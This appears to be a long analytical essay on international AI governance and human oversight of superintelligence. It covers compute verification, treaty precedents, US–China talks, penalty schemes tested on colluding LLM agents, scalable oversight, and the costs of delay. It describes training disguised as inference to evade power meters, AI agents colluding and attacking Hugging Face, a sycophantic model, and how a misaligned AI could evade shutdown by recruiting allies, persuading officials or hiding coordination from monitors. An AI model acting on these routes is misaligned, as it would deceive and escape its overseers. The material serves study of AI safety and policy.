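*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could catch training disguised as inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. The best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. A month's training would therefore take nearly two months on the same chips, giving inspectors longer to notice it. The result applies only to training in which the chips work in step.

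Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Governments could do better because they also have spies and can demand sales records, whereas Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites. The 98.5% in Plan A would still be a very large improvement.

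Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 H100s, about 600 times fewer, which would fit easily in an office basement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, searches for hidden chips will fail before other controls do.

### Why a fixed limit decays

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time that 1,000 of them need to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit is:

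10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on unmonitored chips makes sense at present. But Plan A estimates that 1.5% of chips would go undetected, which would be about 300,000. If these were comparable to H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two hours. Plan A can tolerate the missing chips because it lets both countries openly develop much more powerful systems, while under the MIRI draft inspectors would have to find nearly all of them.

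Violations become harder to detect each year because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years after signing | H100s needed to train the same model in 29 days | Training compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 333 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
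| 2 | 111 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 37 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Someone could therefore train the prohibited model on fewer than 16 chips within four years, while staying far below the limit on training compute. Inspectors could lower the limits each year, but they would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. OpenAI's objection that stopping development would require global surveillance would then be hard to answer. Miotti, who supports a ban, says in an essay in Persuasion that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

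The decline in the computing power needed may also be uneven, and inspectors might get little warning of a sudden drop. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that now underlies most language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

The MIRI draft restricts research in order to slow this decay. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. However, monitoring electricity use would not reveal that a scientist is thinking about a better algorithm, and governments could abuse the power to question researchers about their ideas. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan,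 but without them a fixed limit would be useful for only a few years.

Training spread over many places is another problem. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are harmless. The first condition would fail if a developer could join many small clusters over the internet. Governments could restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent cheat might disguise the traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, but continued progress could make large training runs undetectable within a decade.

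### What earlier treaties achieved

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them in 2026, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of making fissile material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to find out within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

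The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) worst failure was missing nuclear work at undeclared sites in Iraq. During the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. Inspectors learned how far the programme had advanced only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agreed to them. AI inspectors would face the same problem with undeclared clusters of chips, which are easier to hide than a uranium plant.

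Treaties also did little to prevent accidents. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 12% (1 − 0.99^13). An AI treaty that limited the number of dangerous systems could similarly leave people depending on luck with the systems it allowed.

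The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. The US had ended its own programme without knowing that the Soviet Union was continuing. It survived this mistake partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that made the same mistake about superintelligence might have no other way to protect itself.

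The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave producers a reason to join, and a fund pays poorer countries to switch to substitutes.

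Even this treaty had a serious violation. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They later traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Detecting the violation after six years was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, but in that time a developer with 1,000 chips could complete the training run in the example above about 75 times.

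These well-known cases are not a fair sample of treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved. Agreements on trade and finance generally worked, but most agreements on other subjects did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make those other agreements work better. The evidence is limited because countries choose which treaties to join and nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done. It is still a good reason not to rely on inspection alone.

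| Feature | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers of something essential | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for new chips |
| Outsiders can detect violations | Yes, but slowly | Often, with inspectors | Rarely | Large sites yes, small ones no |
| Members penalise violators or outsiders | Yes, through trade | Sometimes | Rarely | No agreement yet |
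| Members have a substitute for what they give up | Yes | Partly, through civil nuclear power and alliances | Yes, other weapons | Partly, through existing AI |

AI's supply chain is its most helpful feature for international agreements, because governments could use it both to count chips and to punish cheating by withholding new ones. The biggest obstacle is that the most capable AI has no substitute, so a military that gave it up would be at a disadvantage unless its rival did too.

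### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, but against a Chinese company, would be an obvious incident to report.

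Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that on November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) says he didn't mention whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this promise.

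War on the Rocks (2026) stresses that the September measures have no enforcement or verification and are not arms control. They are closer to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The US used it during the 1967 and 1973 Middle East wars to prevent miscalculation. Such measures can be useful in an emergency, but they are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them.

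Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying after the September summit that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year and said he would rather not open up American AI to China. In Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". One would expect such statements from someone who was leading a race and thought winning it was safe.

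China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Xi has been more willing than Trump to support international bodies. In 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. He presented it as a way to set rules and share the benefits of AI, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to limit capability or admit American inspectors.

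People below the level of heads of state have done more. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the US government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Tsinghua's CISS. These contacts could help negotiators start quickly if their leaders changed their minds.

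The speed of negotiation would matter more than it did in the Cold War. The US and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from setting up a hotline to signing their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, in 1972. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, the number of chips needed to train a given AI model would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years.

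## Whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves

If a misaligned system is already superintelligent, the chance of containing it (q) depends on whether people can restrain something that plans better than they do. People restrain one another with penalties, legal duties and the promise of a fair deal, and researchers have proposed using all three on AI agents. Optimists add that boards, courts and voters have long controlled experts who know more than they do.

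### Penalties for AI agents

A company can tell its AI agent not to collude with competitors, but the instruction works only if the agent is disposed to follow it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose adding consequences that don't depend on the agent's disposition. They borrow the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between norms, which specify who must do what and under which conditions, and rules, which also specify a penalty for noncompliance. On this view, training and prompts give AI systems only norms.

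Pierucci and colleagues would publish the rules in a file that describes a "governance graph", a diagram of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. One version has four standings:

| Standing | What it means for the agent | Route back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Normal operation | Not needed |
| Warning | Closer monitoring | Good behaviour until the warning expires |
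| Fined | Loss of money | Credits earned by good behaviour |
| Suspended | Loss of permission to take some actions | A fixed penalty period or a formal review |

A program called the Oracle reads public evidence, such as logs of the agents' actions and messages, and opens a case when it detects a violation. Another program, the Controller, then changes the agent's standing. It can make only the changes that the file lists, and it records each one in a log that nobody can alter. A punished agent has a reason to behave better because it can recover its standing.

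In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two goods to produce. The price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could not communicate, but they could see past output and prices, so they could settle into dividing the market, with each making only one of the goods.

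This is tempting because it raises profits, as in the earlier study that the experiment follows. In that study, the price of each good was 100 minus half of the total output of that good. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, the price of each good settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good it can make for 40 and charges the most profitable price, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

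Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and the governance graph. They graded collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each good, than under normal competition.

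Without rules, the average grade was 3.1 and half of the runs were severe. Under the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8 and severe runs fell to 5.6% (five of 90). The written ban produced no reliable improvement. These results are good evidence that penalties can influence AI agents that ignore an instruction, although an average of 1.8 means a fair amount of market division remained.

However, the test conditions favoured the institution. All the evidence was public, the Controller could always collect a fine, and neither firm could leave the market or interfere with the programs that policed it. The firms also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it, so reminders may explain part of the effect. The models were small, fast and well behind the frontier by late 2026.

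Like fines for companies, these penalties deter an agent only if they outweigh what it gains by breaking the rules. No penalty would outweigh permanent control of everything, and nobody could enforce one against an agent that had such control. Governance graphs therefore look most useful for agents that remain weaker than the institution, and many ordinary commercial agents could fit that description for years.

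Pierucci and colleagues also claim that institutions are easier to check than agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might interact badly, whereas an inspector can check one graph and then track each agent's standing. This does reduce the work, but only if the Oracle can detect violations. Detection becomes harder as agents become more capable, so the approach moves some of the difficulty from the agents to the Oracle rather than removing it.

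They add that human institutions get help from conscience and reputation, which AI systems may lack, and conclude that AI governance should rely on formal penalties alone. The premise may be right, but it makes it less likely that penalties alone would work. Police forces can be small because most people don't steal even when they could get away with it.

### Legal duties and legal rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for building more of the restraint into the agent. They think AI agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if the person they work for orders them to. A president who wanted to arrest opponents illegally now needs police officers to do it, and some would refuse. AI agents loyal only to their user would carry out the order.

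O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about laws as people do. Developers could therefore train them on much of the existing law, rather than translate a few laws into computer code as earlier writers imagined. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on corporations, without necessarily giving them rights.

Law-following AI would be a valuable safeguard against the misuse of aligned systems, but it does little to raise q. An agent that reliably obeys the law has already turned out aligned in an important respect, and developers have no better method for training obedience to the law than for training obedience to anything else. A law-following agent would also do nothing about systems that others trained differently.

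Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining the Harvard Kennedy School, gives an example of this problem in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. In April 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 with such thorough safeguards that Casper has never found a community using it to make fake pornography of real people. Four months later, another developer openly released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with far weaker protections, and the fakes spread anyway.

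In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assume that some powerful AI systems will be misaligned. They argue that people would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and that a system expecting this would have reason to attack first. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. A system that could earn and keep what it wants through trade would then have something to lose from a war.

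Suppose a system expects ten years of trade to bring it a total of 100 units of whatever it values. An attack would bring 1,000 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the system does better to trade as long as an attack has less than a 10% chance of success. If the chance rises to 20%, people would have to offer twice as much to keep the peace.

The example also shows the limit of the argument. A superintelligence would be unusually likely to win, and people might have less and less to offer it in return. Property rights could even help a patient system gain power legally. Still, the proposal could be useful with systems near human ability. It also has an advantage over punishment, because a misaligned system that expects fair treatment might admit what it wants, which would give researchers evidence they otherwise struggle to get.

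### How people restrain experts now

People can oversee experts without being cleverer than them. Patients choose surgeons whose work they could not do, and shareholders dismiss chief executives who know the business far better than they do. They judge results, get second opinions, sue for negligence and encourage rivals.

Economists study such relationships as principal–agent problems, in which a principal hires an agent whose work is hard to observe. Suppose a project succeeds 90% of the time if a manager works hard and 50% of the time if she doesn't, and that working hard costs her 10. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds. A bonus for success makes effort worthwhile if:

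(0.9 − 0.5) × bonus ≥ 10

The bonus must be at least 25. At that level, a manager who works hard receives 22.5 on average, which is 12.5 more than her effort cost her. Economists call this surplus a rent. If the project succeeded 80% of the time without her effort, the results would reveal less about whether she had worked hard, so the bonus would have to be 100 and the rent would be 80. The owner loses more as results become less informative, but the model does not include the manager's intelligence.

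In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to reply to an essay by Paul Christiano, which described a future in which people hand more and more work to AI systems until they lose control. Hanson treated this as a claim about agency problems, and objected that economists had not found that such problems become much worse when agents are cleverer. He argued that an AI agent might collect large rents, but that these would be a cost of doing business, which is very different from a catastrophe.

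In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the exchange and found that principal-agent models gave neither side much support. Economists usually let the agent know more than the principal but seldom make it better at reasoning, and the models' results often change when an assumption changes. The models also typically assume that someone will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay.

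Carlier and Davidson were right to be cautious. The manager in the example can be idle, but she cannot empty the owner's bank account, rewrite the contract or replace the judge. Hanson's argument shows that a more capable agent can still be manageable, but not that it remains so once it can escape the arrangement used to manage it.

Casper is more confident about existing arrangements. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 10%, and he is relatively unworried that a rogue superintelligence would overturn today's structures of power. He doubts that even a data centre from a century in the future would be very powerful if someone dropped it into the present. He also thinks people will usually have time to correct a mistake. He compares the problem to crime, which no society prevents entirely but most keep at a tolerable level.

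Of all systems, Casper most fears the companies and countries that control powerful AI. He notes that the best-known AI failures of 2025, such as a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, came from neglecting precautions that researchers already understood. That is a strong argument for ordinary regulation but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because developers could patch all of the systems involved the same week. Shapira replied that there would be no retries with a superintelligence, and the two disagree most clearly on this point.

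### What the precedent assumes

Human overseers and the experts they oversee think at roughly the same speed, so a chief executive who hides losses from the board has little more time to think than the board does. An AI system that thought 50 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 450 days of thought in nine days, which is how long OpenAI took from the start of the July attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents had probably carried it out. The system would still have to wait for deliveries, experiments and other people, so its advantage would be smallest in the physical world and largest in anything done by computer.

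Oversight also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If a million agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, people have 10,000 false alarms to review daily. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would occupy about 310 full-time staff, which a large company could afford. A billion agents would require more than 310,000 reviewers. In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world that becomes hard for people to understand simply because AI systems are fast, numerous and expert in their own areas. People now have to understand an area before they deploy a system there, and he expected AI to take over that work.

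Experts also depend on the society that punishes them. A surgeon who loses her licence loses her income and colleagues, and she cannot perform operations alone. An AI agent running on a company's chips also depends on people, who supply its electricity and repairs. But it may not care about income or reputation, and its dependence could end if it controlled enough robots, or enough people willing to work for it.

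The most important assumption may be that experts do not all collude. Theranos, an American company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, had two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, on its board. The board didn't discover that the technology didn't work. The truth came out largely because two young employees, one of them Shultz's grandson, took their doubts to outsiders. Large conspiracies among people tend to leak because the members have different consciences, ambitions and fears.

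Thousands of copies of one model would share the same training, so they might not differ in ways that would lead one to report the others. Copies could still disagree if developers gave them different instructions or rewarded them for exposing one another. But researchers have found that models can sometimes hide coordination from simple monitors, so overseers cannot rely on one copy to report the rest.

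### Setting people against each other

A main point of Christiano's second Hinton Lecture (Toronto, November 10) was that an AI system trying to avoid restraint would not have to defeat all of humanity, because humanity seldom acts together. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) covers the advantages AI systems might have in hacking, politics, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and why shutting them down is harder than it sounds.

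Christiano told his audience that such a system could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether an AI was out of control, the government was abusing AI, or a technology company was. Each explanation would suggest a different response. A citizen who believed the government was staging a coup would have good reason to resist a shutdown order meant to protect her.

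Recent events suggest that people with the authority to remove a system may be unable to do so if enough others depend on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them complained, although the model had not planned any of this. Investors, customers and perhaps whole governments would depend on a superintelligence even before it tried to recruit anyone.

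AI systems are also becoming very good at persuasion, as two large studies from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford show. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that developers could make a model considerably more persuasive about politics through further training, and that the methods that did so tended to make it less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

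Persuading somebody to give to charity is much easier than persuading an officer to disobey an order. People also hear from friends, newspapers and opponents, who can use AI too. Even so, the results suggest that an institution whose members are individually sensible may still fail if a system can talk to each of them privately, at length, and more convincingly than any human colleague. Votes are often close and a shutdown order may depend on only a few people, so the system might need to persuade very few of them.

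One defence is to limit the contact. A court could forbid an AI system from communicating off the record with the judges and officials who decide its case, as courts already do with the parties to a lawsuit. This would work best before the system had public supporters, who could lobby on its behalf without being told to.

### When institutions stop needing people

Institutions could also fail without a misaligned system working against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could stop serving them without anyone deciding that they should. Companies and states that keep people in charge would be slower and more expensive, and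 would lose ground to those that don't.

A government that gets four-fifths of its revenue from taxing its citizens' wages loses 40% of its total revenue if wages halve, so it has a strong interest in their prosperity. If wages supplied only a tenth of its revenue and AI companies supplied the rest, it would lose 5%. Some states that depend on oil revenue are in a similar position, and many of them are undemocratic. The parts of society could also weaken each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the law, which could make it easier to do without workers.

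David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that something like this happened to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. The comparison is partly reassuring, since British aristocrats survived their loss of power and many of them stayed rich. But the people who gained that power were also human, with similar needs for food, land and clean air.

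Norway is a better example for the optimists. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But its government still needs nurses, soldiers and tax officials, who could refuse to serve a dictator. Rich countries also look after retired people who no longer work, but pensioners can vote, and politicians have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Neither example shows how institutions would behave if they needed almost nobody.

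The philosopher Adam Bales raises a different objection in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is likely overall, but it is less reassuring about q, which already assumes a superintelligence.

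Gradual disempowerment could also weaken institutions before they are needed. An inspectorate founded while governments still depend on their citizens might be well funded and independent. Twenty years later it could have the same legal powers but answer to a legislature that no longer has much reason to care what voters think. If the first serious alignment failure came then, q would be lower than when the inspectorate opened.

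### Overseers with AI of their own

The main reply is that people will use AI to help them oversee superintelligence. AI could give regulators the speed and numbers they lack, much as computers help tax inspectors catch people who use computers themselves. According to BetaKit, Christiano predicted in October that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would need AI systems to review other AI systems.

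People may be able to oversee systems more capable than themselves, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In a method called debate, two models argue for different answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a less capable judge decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they guessed without help. However, the debaters' only real advantage was that they had read the story. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judge, who might not be able to follow its best arguments.

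Joshua Engels and colleagues studied that problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then helps to check the next. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. Success rates fell as the gap grew. The games were simplified, so the figures are poor estimates of q, but they suggest that oversight weakens quickly when the system is much stronger than its overseer.

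AI systems that assist with oversight have to be competent enough to understand what they are checking and honest enough to report what they find. Meeting both requirements is difficult because people may be unable to check a strong assistant, while a weaker one that they can test thoroughly and have good grounds to trust will miss more. Developers could compromise by having a trusted weaker model review everything and pass the most suspicious cases to people, but people would still have to be able to understand those cases.

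AI assistants, like other layers of protection, add the most protection when they fail for different reasons from the system they watch. A regulator might therefore use models from several companies and reward them for finding one another's faults. It could test their competence by planting known violations, as with human inspectors. This would be a poor test of loyalty, because an assistant that reported every minor fault might still stay silent about an attempt to take over if it expected to benefit.

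An AI monitor can warn a regulator within a second, but the warning achieves little if the regulator needs a month to get a court order. OpenAI's guidelines recommend automatic pauses for training runs. A law could extend these pauses to systems in use and let people decide afterwards whether to restart them. But this would give the monitor a great deal of power, which an attacker could try to use to shut down a hospital or a rival.

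Casper told Shapira that he would halt research on overseeing superhuman systems, because companies that feel safer will build more of them and take greater risks. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use. For example, if ten systems each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. If better oversight halves the risk of each system but companies respond by building 30, the total rises to about 26%.

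Casper makes a strong case against treating oversight research as a substitute for regulation. But stopping the research would be risky, because a company might build superintelligence anyway, and nobody would then know how to oversee it. Limiting the number or capability of systems would address his worry more directly.

People working on the problem do not claim to have solved it. Tom Reed interviewed a researcher who had recently started a nonprofit called Resolution to pursue neglected approaches. The researcher thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence, which would make success with today's models a weak guide to whether the plans will work on later ones.

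A chain of overseers is also no more reliable than its weakest step. If each of five successive systems has a 95% chance of being checked correctly by the one before it, all five checks will be correct about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Raising each chance to 99% would make that about 95%. A mistake at any step is particularly dangerous because the untrustworthy system then helps to approve its successors.

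People can choose how much capability increases at each step. Small increases, with time to test each system before it oversees another, would keep overseers closer to the systems they check. Rapid automated research would widen the gap, since a company might develop several generations of systems in the time it takes to examine one. Christiano recommends an early slowdown, which according to Gibbs would mean not training bigger and more capable models for now. That would also give overseers time to catch up.

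## What strong institutions could cost

During a slowdown, people would go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Institutions strong enough to impose a slowdown could also abuse their power, outlast their purpose or protect the wrong companies.

### What a delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

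His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, a launch now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

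Few people propose never building superintelligence under any conditions, so Bostrom's results on delay are more useful. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum GreaterWrong gives these best waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
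|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He would therefore move quickly until such a system exists and then, in many cases, pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This conflicts with the case for pausing early, before anyone has a dangerous model to steal.

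A simpler calculation uses the actual death rate of 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end most deaths, a one-year delay leaves people now living no worse off on average if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.7 percentage points. For example, if the risk today is 10%, launching now gives them a 90% chance of a good outcome. After a year's delay, 99.3% of them will still be alive, so they do equally well if the risk has fallen to 9.4%, a reduction of about a sixteenth.

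Bostrom's model sets a higher bar because it uses a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. This gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years. His formula for the best delay is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so r is 0.105. The best delay is then eight months if m₀ is 2.5%, and about 12 years if m₀ is 0.7%. The 12-year figure is too high, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the comparison suggests that Bostrom's shorter delays are much too short even by his own standard.

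Waiting also does more harm to people who are old, ill or poor, so they have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A government that slowed general AI could reduce this harm by spending more on medical research, including research with narrower AI systems. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait.

### Growth against extinction

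In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks at wealth as well as lifespan. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He stresses that he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid danger, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying. In Jones's model, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches growth divided by risk, which is 10% / 1% = 10.

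How soon that happens depends on how much people value extra wealth. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the ratio is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, the ratio in one standard version of the model is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, growth divided by risk would be 5, below today's ratio of 6, and society should not use the AI at all.

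This caution weakens if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once. In the version with a ceiling, it accepts a risk of up to 5% for fast growth alone, and up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Extra wealth matters less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life directly offset a chance of dying.

### When future generations count

Suppose humanity could survive for another million years. A one-year delay would then take away about a millionth of its future, while extinction would take away all of it. Assuming future people count as much as those alive now, and nothing else threatens them, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

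Other threats make waiting riskier. If pandemics and wars carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to compensate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explores this trade-off and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder adds that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

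When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for an AI that immediately gives people unlimited wealth falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. But Jones is comparing AI with never having it. A delay only postpones those longer lives, so the 91% limit is not a reason to hurry.

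People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers objected that parents want their children to flourish and that most people do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that people also care about their ageing parents, which favours haste. The readers' objection is convincing against the 97% figure, because a 60-year-old might accept dangerous surgery for herself and still refuse to make her grandchildren undergo it with her.

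### How a safety authority could become a monopoly

A body able to stop superintelligence everywhere would have to know where advanced chips are, inspect AI companies and shut down any project that refused to stop. It would probably need powerful AI of its own to do the checking. A government with these capabilities could stop all other projects while continuing its own.

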